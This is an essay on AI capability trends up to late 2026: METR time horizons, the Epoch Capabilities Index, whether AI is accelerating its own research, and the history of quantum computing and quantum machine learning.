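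In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025) give later scores for three difficult tests and point out that models improved mostly without larger training runs.

| Test | Earlier score | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (the hardest science questions) | 75% (December 2024) | 85% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from over 100 fields) | 5% (January 2025) | 25% |
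| FrontierMath (problems that take experts hours or days) | 10% (January 2025) | 25% |

The leading models had little room left to improve on GPQA. A test is saturated once models answer nearly every question. It then no longer shows which model is better, and the last few points may depend mainly on mistakes in the answer key. Karnofsky (2025), in *AI Has Been Surprising for Years*, wrote that it had become difficult to create a lasting benchmark. AI's work in mathematics soon went beyond tests. Zvi, in the November 2026 weekly AI news survey *AI #196*, reports that Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis.

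### How METR builds a time horizon

A percentage score on a test also doesn't show how hard the questions are, so METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the current version.

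METR first pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, to attempt its tasks as quickly as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of the task. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates. An agent then attempts each task six times, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. METR finally fits a logistic curve, which describes how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. One way to write the curve is:

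chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% time horizon, and k determines how steeply success falls. When t equals h, the fraction is one half. The 80% horizon, the task length at which the curve passes 80%, is h divided by 4^(1/k).

A model's time horizon can be much shorter when a higher success rate is required. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. If its 50% horizon was 16 hours, a logistic curve through both points has a slope k of about 0.84 and gives a 99% horizon of only about four minutes. METR doesn't report 99% horizons, because they would require many more very short tasks and a few broken tasks could ruin the result.

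METR (2026) acknowledges in a note on the method's limits that the 80% figure is not an independent measurement. The fitted curve has only two parameters, so it can't fit short and long tasks separately. If a new model does better on the longest tasks and no worse on short ones, the curve flattens, and the 80% horizon can fall.

A time horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long an agent can work, and agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The 50% in a 50% horizon is an average across tasks of that length, and an agent's success rate can vary widely from one task to another. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

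### The series and its doubling times

The table combines figures from METR's January 2026 update with rounder ones from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) and, for Claude Opus 4.6, from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). METR corrected a calculation error in March 2026, so the January figures for the newer models are probably somewhat too high. Lee, for example, gives GPT-5 about 3 hours.

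| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 30 seconds | – |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | about 40 minutes | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
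| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |

The doubling time depends on where the trend starts. In January, METR (2026) calculated 196 days for the whole period since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. These correspond to growth of 3.6, 6.9 and 17 times a year, so the starting year makes a large difference even to a one-year forecast.

Forecasters who allowed for some acceleration were still too cautious. In January 2026, Cotra, who had joined METR, predicted a 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40 hours. Seven weeks later, she wrote that this forecast already felt much too conservative. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert surveyed in April and May expected the best 80% horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the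 end of 2026. Mythos Preview came within 20 minutes of that before the survey closed.

### Why the strongest models outgrew the test

METR warns that it can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with the tasks it used until autumn 2026. To estimate a model's horizon, it needs some tasks that are easy for the model and some that are too hard. Opus 4.6 solved several of the hardest tasks, so the data set little upper limit on its horizon, which is why its confidence interval reaches 66 hours.

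METR's suite contained 228 tasks, but only 31 took a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on five of those 31 and relied on estimates for the others. According to *How to game the METR plot*, a critical forum post, only 14 tasks in the previous version were in the range of lengths that decided the ranking of leading models. Solving one or two more of them could lengthen a model's measured time horizon considerably. Many of those tasks involved cybersecurity and machine learning, which laboratories already train their models on, so progress on them may not carry over to other work.

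In November 2026, METR published a new version of its task suite with much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the new suite. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that the best models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months. The new suite can measure longer horizons, but METR's figures for how long the longest tasks take people are again estimates.

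### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's regularly updated version of the scale that Ho, Denain and colleagues built from many benchmarks, avoids the problem of a single test running out of hard tasks. When models saturate an old test, harder ones can replace it, as long as enough models have taken both the old and new tests. The index has no natural unit. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 points and GPT-5 to 150, so a gain of 14 points is meaningful only in comparison with the differences between models' scores. A time horizon is easier to interpret but depends much more on one organization's tasks.

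Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's own version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report. That is only 17% faster than Epoch's rate. Both trends are linear, while time horizons grow exponentially, but they are compatible because each extra point can represent a constant percentage increase in the length of tasks.

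### Whether progress sped up after 2024

METR's doubling times suggest a clear acceleration after 2024, but the choice of tasks accounts for some of it. The doubling time since 2024 was 89 days with the new tasks and 109 days with the older ones. The new tasks lowered the horizon estimates for GPT-4 by 35% to 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which makes the same progress look faster. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, compared seven models that METR had measured with both sets of tasks and found that when a horizon doubled on the old scale, it grew by a factor of about 2.3 on the new one.

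The time scale may also distort the trend. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped METR's assumption that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. In his reanalysis, 30-minute tasks were barely harder for AI than 2-minute tasks. Extending AI's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

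Leading models crossed the easy stretch between early 2023 and late 2024, so part of the rapid growth in 2024 may reflect how METR measures difficulty. But that can't explain the growth from one hour to about 12 between February 2025 and February 2026, because all of it took place on the harder part of the scale. If anything, Fithian's result makes that later growth more impressive.

Others accept that horizons grew faster but doubt that this will last. When OpenAI trained o1, reinforcement learning still used little compute compared with pretraining, so laboratories could increase it very quickly. *thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, a forum comment, argues that this growth must slow once the two stages use about the same amount of compute. In that case, the burst would have brought the long-term trend forward by less than a year. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so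 far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) writes that he had thought a large increase in reinforcement learning might produce sudden jumps. By August 2025, he had found a doubling time of 135 days for that year and no very large jump.

More recent evidence points to a lasting acceleration at at least one company. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) summarizes an 11-week investigation by METR. On Anthropic's version of the index, which includes unreleased models, the company's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Zvi concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the results for public models alone could be explained by a single jump at Mythos, with no change in the rate before or after it. Outsiders can see only the public models, so they could hardly have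 determined whether the acceleration was lasting.

### Compute and time horizons

The trend in time horizons would be easier to project if researchers knew how it depended on training compute, but little data connects the two. Of the 62 important models Costa collected, only seven had both an estimate of training compute and a METR horizon. He found no compute estimate for any closed model released in 2026. All 35 open models in the sample had compute estimates, but METR had measured none of them with its current tasks.

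The capability data also come mostly from METR, which produced 52 of the 71 measurements (73%) in Costa's collection. If METR's tasks are unrepresentative, all 52 measurements share the same error. Costa chose the models himself, so the percentages don't describe all AI models, but a larger sample would still lack the compute figures that companies keep secret.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, used theory to fill the gap. In their model, the time horizon grows with effective compute, through larger training runs or better algorithms. The algorithms come from experiments, and these need compute too. New ideas get harder to find, so efficiency can keep growing at a steady rate only if the compute for experiments keeps growing. Both ways of lengthening the horizon therefore depend on compute, and if training and experiments grow together,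 the result is simple:

growth rate of time horizon = c × growth rate of compute

The constant c comes from past data. Whatever its value, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon, so the horizon takes twice as long to double.

Whitfill and colleagues tested part of this on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Developers had built the models in each family with the same methods at different sizes, so the models differed mainly in compute. The logarithm of the horizon rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute, and one slope fitted both families well. But the line flattened somewhat for the largest models, and most of the horizons were estimates from other benchmarks. Whitfill and colleagues do not consider the evidence decisive.

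OpenAI's spending plans imply that its compute will grow more slowly from about 2028. With that slowdown, AI would be projected to complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2033, rather than in 2029 as on the earlier trend. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years. It would be longer because models would reach that milestone later, so more of the progress towards it would fall in the period of slower growth.

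The dates already look too late, because Whitfill and colleagues started from a doubling time of seven months. At that rate, a horizon of 50 minutes in early 2025 would not have reached a working week until the spring of 2028, about a year and a half after GPT-6 Astra is said to have reached it. The rule could still be right. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it grows from a week to a month in about seven months. Under the rule, that would take 15 months if the growth rate of compute halved.

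A more serious objection to the forecast by Whitfill and colleagues is that it leaves out AI's help with research, because it assumes that only compute limits progress in algorithms. When METR investigated Anthropic, it attributed most of the acceleration to this help, and it was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. The forecast is therefore best read as an estimate of what a compute slowdown would do without such help.

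### Benchmarks and useful work at the end of 2026

Most of METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and results that a program can check. Lee points out that real tasks often depend on other tasks or other people, and that colleagues may disagree about whether they were done well. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic checks. The people METR timed were new to the material, so a task listed at two hours might take less time for someone who knows the project.

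Companies have begun to publish results from their own work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its agents completed research tasks without help. Between March and October 2026, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The rate varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

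If we treat the two groups as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, we can apply METR's formula to these figures. The 50% horizon then rises from about 50 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October, doubling every five months. That is fast, but 2.2 hours is far below the working week that METR's new tasks suggest. Part of the gap may exist because OpenAI's researchers know their own projects and so need less time for the same work. They may also have given the agents harder tasks as the models improved.

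At 80% success, the same curves give about 13 minutes in March and 16 in October, so agents became only slightly more reliable. These figures are weak evidence because they extrapolate from two points to much shorter tasks. But Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, also found that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than extensions of METR's chart predicted. He argues that tests a computer can grade leave out the messy work that makes up most jobs, and that the gap between benchmarks and real work is growing.

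The benchmark trend could still be real despite this gap. Agents doubled their success rate on OpenAI's own tasks in seven months, which is hard to reconcile with the stall that people expected in 2024. Pretraining has also kept improving. According to Zvi, OpenAI published data in November 2026 showing that its models' perplexity had fallen over the years, and proposed using perplexity to track the pace of AI development. Marcus was more accurate about reliability than about progress, since a model that succeeds half the time on week-long tasks can still fail on much shorter ones.

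By late November, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, which shared the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested both models and four others on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of the six met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. METR tested judgement in its new suite by asking models to design AI evaluations, and its researchers found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

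## Whether AI has sped up its own development

AI can speed up AI research by taking over coding and routine experiments, long before it has the judgement of a good researcher. The no-singularity assumption therefore fails if AI helps enough to change the trends, even if people still run the research.

The 2016 survey covered the more extreme case, in which machines could replace AI researchers. According to AI Impacts, the median respondent gave this a 0% chance of happening within ten years and a 1% chance within twenty. Other respondents, who were asked for a date instead of a probability, thought it would take 25 years to reach a 10% chance. They were right about replacement, since laboratories still depended on human researchers in late 2026. But they did not estimate how much AI might speed up those researchers' work.

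The debate is often confused because people use "recursive self-improvement" to mean different things. METR (2026) found that some apply it to any feedback from AI to AI research, while others reserve it for growth faster than exponential, or for AI improving itself without people. In the loosest sense, recursive self-improvement began some time ago. Genewein and colleagues, for example, think it plausible that reasoning models are already producing better training data for their successors.

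### When the loop sustains itself

AI can help improve AI without causing explosive progress, because ideas usually get harder to find. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) cites a study by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that many industries put increasing effort into research but get less from each unit of effort. Progress can accelerate without more people or chips only if AI's help outweighs this decline.

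Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, turn this into a condition. They combine human researchers, AI researchers and the compute for experiments into one quantity, research effort. In simpler notation than theirs, the loop sustains itself if

r × u × c > 1

- r is the percentage gain in algorithmic efficiency that 1% more research effort eventually brings. The harder ideas are to find, the smaller it is.
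- u is the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index.
- c is the number of points gained when algorithmic efficiency rises by a factor of e (about 2.7).

Suppose r is 1, so each time efficiency doubles, research effort must also double to keep efficiency growing at the same rate. Cunningham and colleagues estimate c at about 6.5, so doubling efficiency adds 4.5 points. If the first doubling takes a year and each point adds 10% to research effort, effort grows only about 1.5-fold. The second doubling then takes almost 16 months, and each later one takes longer still. If each point instead adds 20%, effort grows 2.3-fold, and the second doubling takes less than 11 months. The doubling times would keep shrinking by the same proportion, so infinitely many doublings would fit into a little over eight years.

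That is a singularity in the mathematical sense, but it requires r, u and c to stay constant. Genewein and colleagues expect friction to slow such growth long before it becomes infinite, producing an S-shaped curve. One reason is that AI may help with only part of the work. If two parts of training each use half the compute, reducing one part's compute a thousandfold cuts the total by only about half. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, which ends unless AI can also improve the other part.

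### Trials with programmers

The quantity u is the most uncertain of the three, because it is hard to measure how much AI helps researchers. The best-designed studies are of programming, which is only part of AI research.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomized trial conducted for METR with 16 programmers. The programmers listed 246 real tasks in open-source projects to which they had contributed for an average of five years. For nearly every task, a simulated coin flip determined whether they could use AI. When they could, they mostly used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet in a code editor.

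Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The programmers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and after the trial they still thought it had saved them 20%. Economists and machine learning experts had predicted savings of almost 40%.

The slowdown may not apply to other settings, because the projects were large and had strict standards, the programmers already knew them well, and fewer than half had used that editor before. The programmers also misjudged AI's effect on their own speed by about 40 percentage points, and this finding is more likely to apply elsewhere. It is a good reason to distrust surveys that ask researchers how much AI speeds them up.

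METR (2026) started a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. Among the ten who had taken part in the first trial, AI reduced the time per task by 18%, with a confidence interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. Among the new recruits the reduction was 4%, and the confidence interval also included zero. METR considers these results unreliable and thinks they probably underestimate the time saved, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One programmer finished none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden.

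Despite the problem with self-reports, METR (2026) then surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026 about how AI had affected their work. Their median estimates of the increase in the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times across three versions of the question, while their median estimate of the increase in speed was 3 times. Speed can rise more than value because people use AI for tasks they otherwise wouldn't bother with, such as building a dashboard for their data.

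Looking back, respondents estimated that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, around when the first trial measured a slowdown. The participants and questions were different, so the two results don't contradict each other, but the difference adds to the doubt. METR's own staff, who knew about the trial, reported smaller gains than any other group in the survey.

More code hasn't led to much more finished software either. Kim's *Do AI coding tools actually make developers more productive?* reports on a study of over 100,000 programmers, in which agents that work alongside the programmer increased lines of code by 741% but releases by only 20%. A Harvard study of more than 700 companies suggests why. According to UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases*, the companies produced 30% more code after introducing agents, but submitted changes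 took 49% longer to reach the product, largely because people still had to review them.

### What the laboratories report

*RSI Is the New AGI* reports Anthropic's claim that Claude writes 80% of the company's code, up from less than 5% before the preview of its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic also says that each engineer adds about eight times as much code per day as in 2024. In the GitHub study, a similar increase of 8.4-fold led to a 20% rise in releases. A research laboratory isn't a typical software company, so its gain may be much larger than 20%, but the amount of code is a poor measure of that gain.

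Anthropic has also tried to measure research itself. In one of its tests, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time, compared with 50% for models from 2025. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, although its own models made the ratings. Zvi quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's figures, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and may do almost all of it by the end of the year.

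A chart published by OpenAI and reproduced by Willison (2026) shows the median OpenAI researcher's use of coding agents rising from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 a day in late August. This is better evidence that the agents are useful than an opinion poll, because OpenAI could have used that computation for something else, but it measures the cost of the agents' help rather than the results.

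The opinions of laboratory staff are the weakest evidence. Anthropic's staff estimated in April 2026 that Claude made them about four times as productive. In informal polls that October, some estimates reached 12 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR gave these answers very little weight, because people had put little effort into them and one person's speedup doesn't carry over to a whole company. METR (2026) had already criticized the staff survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report for its small sample and the framing of its questions.

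### Whether the loop is strong enough

Cunningham and colleagues put r at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency, the number of researchers and the compute available for experiments each roughly tripled every year. With c at 6.5, their condition for the loop to sustain itself is that one more point on the index raises research effort by at least 15%.

The index rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. If AI's help grew over that period from nothing to the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported, each point added about 9%. By this estimate, the loop was not yet strong enough. The fourfold gain is probably exaggerated, and with the 1.4- to 2-fold gain from METR's survey, each point would have added only 2% to 4%.

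The threshold is uncertain, however. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year when every stage of development is counted. That would raise r to about 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7%, so a 9% gain per point would be enough. An average since early 2025 also hides any recent increase in the gain per point, and they think each point now adds more than it used to. They conclude that self-sustaining acceleration was probably not under way but might begin soon.

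One argument against this is that AI may so far be making only the easy improvements. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent to a robot that helps pick apples but can reach only the low ones. The robot does impressive work on its first day, but another week in the orchard won't let it reach the remaining apples.

METR tested whether AI can speed up AI development, using a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. People had already made training 33 times faster in 82 steps. According to The Decoder, METR estimated that a further 1% speedup took about 16 hours of human work and cost $2,500. METR then gave six AI models the highly optimized program and a budget of up to $10,000 each, which should have been enough for people to achieve a speedup of about 4%. The models made only small contributions. These estimates are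 rough, and the newest models may do better.

Compute could also limit the loop. If new algorithms help mainly in large training runs, as Gundlach and colleagues found for the transformer, AI can't improve much by inventing algorithms alone. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. Once A exceeds T, better algorithms add nothing until the laboratory increases its training compute.

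However, AI can also help pay for those chips. Better models earn more revenue, which a company can spend on compute for the next ones. Cunningham and colleagues think this second loop obviously exists within AI companies. Its effect is already part of the spending trend, so a forecaster who extrapolated spending unknowingly included some feedback from AI.

### The dispute over 2026

Public benchmarks can't show whether AI has started to speed up its own development significantly, because people also find ways to speed up progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures and attributed it to reasoning models. Human researchers developed the training method for those models when AI could do little research itself.

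METR's investigation at Anthropic is the best evidence that AI is now causing some of the acceleration. Anthropic had published estimates of at least 1.5 times the earlier pace for Claude Opus 5.5 and 1.7 times for Claude Haiku 5.5. METR's figure of 1.9 was higher because it included unreleased models.

According to Infobae, METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, which means that AI's help alone would make development about 1.7 times as fast. METR called this share very uncertain and said other causes had probably played a large role in late 2025. The true acceleration, it said, could be as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. Most of the gain came from AI assisting researchers rather than working on its own.

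Outsiders can't check much of this. Zvi says that METR's full report was about 100 pages long and that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The comparison could also exaggerate the change, because the index favours tasks that are easy to check, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months, but its view of the obstacles had changed several times during the investigation.

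Anthropic and OpenAI both say that AI is already speeding up its own development, and METR's result supports that claim. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also called for slowing the technology down. Naam, however, sees no matching rise in the rate of progress. The steady climb of Epoch AI's index and the small gains in reliability on OpenAI's own research tasks support his view.

The two readings conflict less than they seem, partly because they are based on different measures. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to improve first at narrow tasks whose results can be checked quickly and reliably, such as optimizing code. Anthropic's models could therefore improve twice as fast on benchmarks without their usefulness in ordinary work growing twice as fast.

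A steady trend is also consistent with AI contributing to its own development. If ideas keep getting harder to find, laboratories need more research effort every year to maintain the same pace. AI may be supplying part of that extra effort and so keeping the trend straight. The no-singularity assumption would still hold, since it requires only that the trends don't bend.

The assumption that AI had not sped up its own development clearly held from 2016 to early 2025. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes engineers in those years using chatbots for short pieces of code, which they copied into their files by hand. The first trial found no speedup from the AI tools of early 2025. The assumption became disputable in October 2025, when the pace at Anthropic picked up. By late 2026, it had probably failed at Anthropic, at least for well-specified tasks, but the evidence that it had failed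 across the industry was much weaker.

This speedup came too late to make much difference to a ten-year forecast. One year at 1.9 times the usual pace adds about 0.9 years of progress, so even if METR is right, ruling out self-acceleration in 2016 would have left a forecaster less than a year behind by late 2026.

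## Quantum computing from 2016 to 2026

An ordinary computer stores information in bits, each either 0 or 1. A quantum computer uses qubits, such as single atoms or small superconducting circuits, whose state can be a combination of 0 and 1. Each value has an amplitude, a number whose squared size is the probability of measuring that value. Amplitudes can be positive or negative, so they can cancel out.

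A group of n qubits has an amplitude for every string of n bits, or 2^n in all. Three qubits have 8 amplitudes, and 50 have about 10^15. A gate is an operation on one or two qubits that changes the amplitudes, and a sequence of gates is called a circuit. Measuring n qubits yields only one string of n bits, so the common description of a quantum computer as trying every answer at once is misleading. An algorithm helps only if its gates make the amplitudes of wrong answers cancel, and researchers know how to arrange this for only a few kinds of problem.

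Qubits are also unreliable. Heat, vibrations and imperfect control signals disturb them, and engineers call these disturbances noise. According to IBM's *A Decade of Quantum on the Cloud* (2026), a typical two-qubit gate on the company's Heron r3 processor fails 0.117% of the time. At that rate, the chance of at least one failure reaches 50% after about 600 gates, and many useful algorithms need millions or billions of them.

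Error correction spreads the information in one "logical" qubit over several physical ones. In the simplest scheme, three qubits carry the same value, and the machine repeatedly checks whether neighbours agree. The checks show which qubit has flipped without revealing the value, which is necessary because measuring the value would destroy the combination of 0 and 1. The logical qubit fails only if at least two of the three flip between checks. If each has a 0.1% chance of flipping in that time, this happens about three times in a million. Practical codes need more qubits because they must also correct errors in the signs of the amplitudes, and because the checks themselves can fail. Larger codes therefore help only if the physical error rate is below a certain threshold, above which the extra qubits add more errors than they correct.

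### The hopes of 2016 and 2017

In May 2016, IBM put a processor with five superconducting qubits online for anyone to use. IBM (2016) expected processors with 50 to 100 qubits within a decade and hoped that quantum computing would "unlock new facets of artificial intelligence". The five-qubit processor was useful only for learning about quantum computing. Physics Today's *IBM makes a quantum processor available for use online* (2016) notes that an ordinary computer could simulate it faster than it ran.

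The Canadian company D-Wave already sold much larger machines of a different kind, called annealers. The user of an annealer encodes an optimization problem in the interactions between the qubits instead of running a sequence of gates. The qubits then settle into a low-energy state that represents a good solution. Denchev and Boixo (2015), in *What is the Computational Value of Finite Range Tunneling?*, reported that a D-Wave machine at Google had solved problems with 945 variables about 100 million times faster than a classical method called simulated annealing.

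That figure is weak evidence about computers in general, because the classical method ran on a single processor core and the researchers had designed the problems to favor quantum effects. The problems contained tall, narrow energy barriers, which quantum effects can cross much more easily than simulated annealing can. Denchev and Boixo acknowledged that other classical methods could solve most problems of this type about as fast as the D-Wave machine.

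Google's researchers made a bolder forecast two years later in *Commercialize Quantum Technologies in Five Years* (Mohseni, Read and colleagues, 2017). They thought a fully error-corrected machine was at least a decade away, since factoring a 2,000-bit number in a day would take 100 million qubits. But they expected smaller machines without full error correction to earn money within five years by simulating molecules and materials, solving optimization problems, and drawing the samples from complicated probability distributions that some machine learning methods need.

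They admitted that nobody had proved these machines would be fast enough, but compared them to neural networks, which had also lacked theoretical guarantees and succeeded once computers became powerful enough. The analogy is weak because small neural networks were already useful in the 1990s, when banks used them to read cheques, whereas small quantum computers had not yet done anything useful better than ordinary ones.

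When the five years ended in 2022, there was still no commercial task for which a quantum computer was the better choice. In February 2025, Hartmut Neven, who heads Google's quantum laboratory and co-wrote the 2017 forecast, again expected real-world applications within five years, according to OODA Loop's *Google says commercial quantum computing applications arriving within five years*. Nvidia's Jensen Huang had recently suggested about 20 years, and ThePrint reports that his remarks reduced the value of quantum computing companies by about $8 billion.

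### Quantum computers for ordinary users

Early quantum computers reached ordinary users, mainly through the cloud. Anyone can open a free account with IBM and run circuits on a real processor. All of IBM's machines now have more than 100 qubits, and the Heron r3 has 156, so the forecast of 50 to 100 was too low. IBM has also built a chip with 1,121 qubits.

The Chinese company SpinQ sells desktop quantum computers with two or three qubits. They use the magnetism of atomic nuclei and work at room temperature. Schools and universities buy them for teaching. The machines offer no computational advantage, because two qubits have 4 amplitudes and three have 8, few enough for a student to track on paper.

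### Linear equations and the cost of loading data

Quantum computing seemed a natural match for machine learning, because both rely on multiplying long lists of numbers by large matrices. Shakirov hoped that new electronic components would speed up training by several orders of magnitude, and thought quantum computing might speed it up even more. *Quantum machine learning* (2017), a review of the field, argued that datasets were outgrowing ordinary computers, but warned that the known quantum algorithms had caveats that limited their practical use.

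Much of the optimism came from HHL, an algorithm that Aram Harrow, Avinatan Hassidim and Seth Lloyd published in 2008. It solves systems of linear equations, Ax = b, where A is a known matrix, b a known list of numbers and x the unknown list. An ordinary computer needs at least as many steps as there are numbers to read. HHL stores the numbers as amplitudes, so 30 qubits can hold a billion of them. Its running time grows only with the logarithm of the length of the list. Researchers soon proposed similar algorithms for classifying data and finding clusters in it.

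Aaronson, in *Quantum Machine Learning Algorithms*, a 2015 essay, examined the conditions behind these speed-ups. Four of them matter most for HHL:

- The machine must be able to load b quickly. Reading a billion numbers one by one takes a billion steps, which cancels the advantage. Most proposals assume a quantum memory that can read many entries in superposition, and nobody has built a large one.
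- The matrix must have a convenient structure, for example because most of its entries are zero.
- Small changes in b must not cause very large changes in x, or the algorithm becomes slow.
- The user must need only a summary of x. The solution is stored in amplitudes, and each measurement gives only one position in the list, so reading all the numbers takes at least as many repetitions as there are numbers.

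Ordinary datasets rarely meet all of these conditions, though a useful application is still possible. HHL also suits older statistical methods better than deep learning. A neural network applies a nonlinear function after every layer, but quantum gates act on amplitudes linearly, so a quantum computer can't simply run a deep network faster.

For a while, recommendation systems looked like an application that avoided these problems. A film service has a huge table of users' film ratings, most of them missing, and wants to suggest a film that a given user would like. It needs only one good suggestion, which a measurement can provide, rather than the whole completed table. In 2016, Iordanis Kerenidis and Anupam Prakash published a quantum algorithm for this task that was exponentially faster than any known classical one.

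*A quantum-inspired classical algorithm for recommendation systems* (Tang, 2018) then removed the exponential advantage. The quantum algorithm required the ratings to be stored in a data structure that let the machine load them quickly as amplitudes. Ewin Tang, an undergraduate at the University of Texas, noticed that the same structure lets an ordinary computer pick entries at random, with probabilities proportional to their squares. A modest number of these samples is enough to approximate the table and make a recommendation. Like the quantum algorithm's running time, the classical algorithm's grows only with a power of the logarithm of the table's size.

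Tang later applied the same idea to principal component analysis, a standard way to find the main patterns in data. *a setback for quantum machine learning* (2021), a physicist's blog post on that result, urges caution about estimates of quantum speed-ups that assume fast access to data. If the quantum computer gets its data in a convenient form, the classical computer it is compared with should too.

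Quantum algorithms still have some advantage over methods like Tang's. *The Quartic Gap Between Quantum and Dequantized Algorithms for Linear Algebra* (2026) concludes that the remaining gap is a fourth power and that no classical method of this kind can close it. If the quantum algorithm needs 100 steps, the classical one may need 100 million. This advantage is far smaller than an exponential one, and it still depends on loading the data quickly.

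### Circuits that are hard to train

Researchers also tried to build quantum versions of neural networks for noisy machines. Each network is a circuit of quantum gates, and each gate has an adjustable angle that acts as a weight. The quantum computer runs the circuit many times, and an ordinary computer uses the measurements to estimate how to change the angles to reduce the loss.

In 2018, Jarrod McClean and colleagues at Google showed that this usually fails for large circuits with random starting angles. The slope of the loss, which determines how to change each angle, shrinks exponentially as the number of qubits grows. Researchers call the resulting flat landscape a barren plateau.

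The problem is severe because every slope has to be estimated from random measurements, and detecting a slope of size g takes about 1/g² of them. If the typical slope halves with every two additional qubits, it is about 3 × 10^(−8) at 50 qubits, and a single estimate takes about 10^15 runs of the circuit. At 10,000 runs a second, that would take more than 3,000 years. Ordinary neural networks can also have slopes that are too small, but a computer can calculate those directly.

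Some circuits avoid barren plateaus, for example because they are shallow or highly symmetric. In 2023, Marco Cerezo and colleagues examined such circuits and found that the structure that kept the slopes large also confined the relevant part of the computation to a small set of amplitudes, which an ordinary computer could simulate. The ordinary computer sometimes needed measurements from a quantum computer first, but it could then do the training alone.

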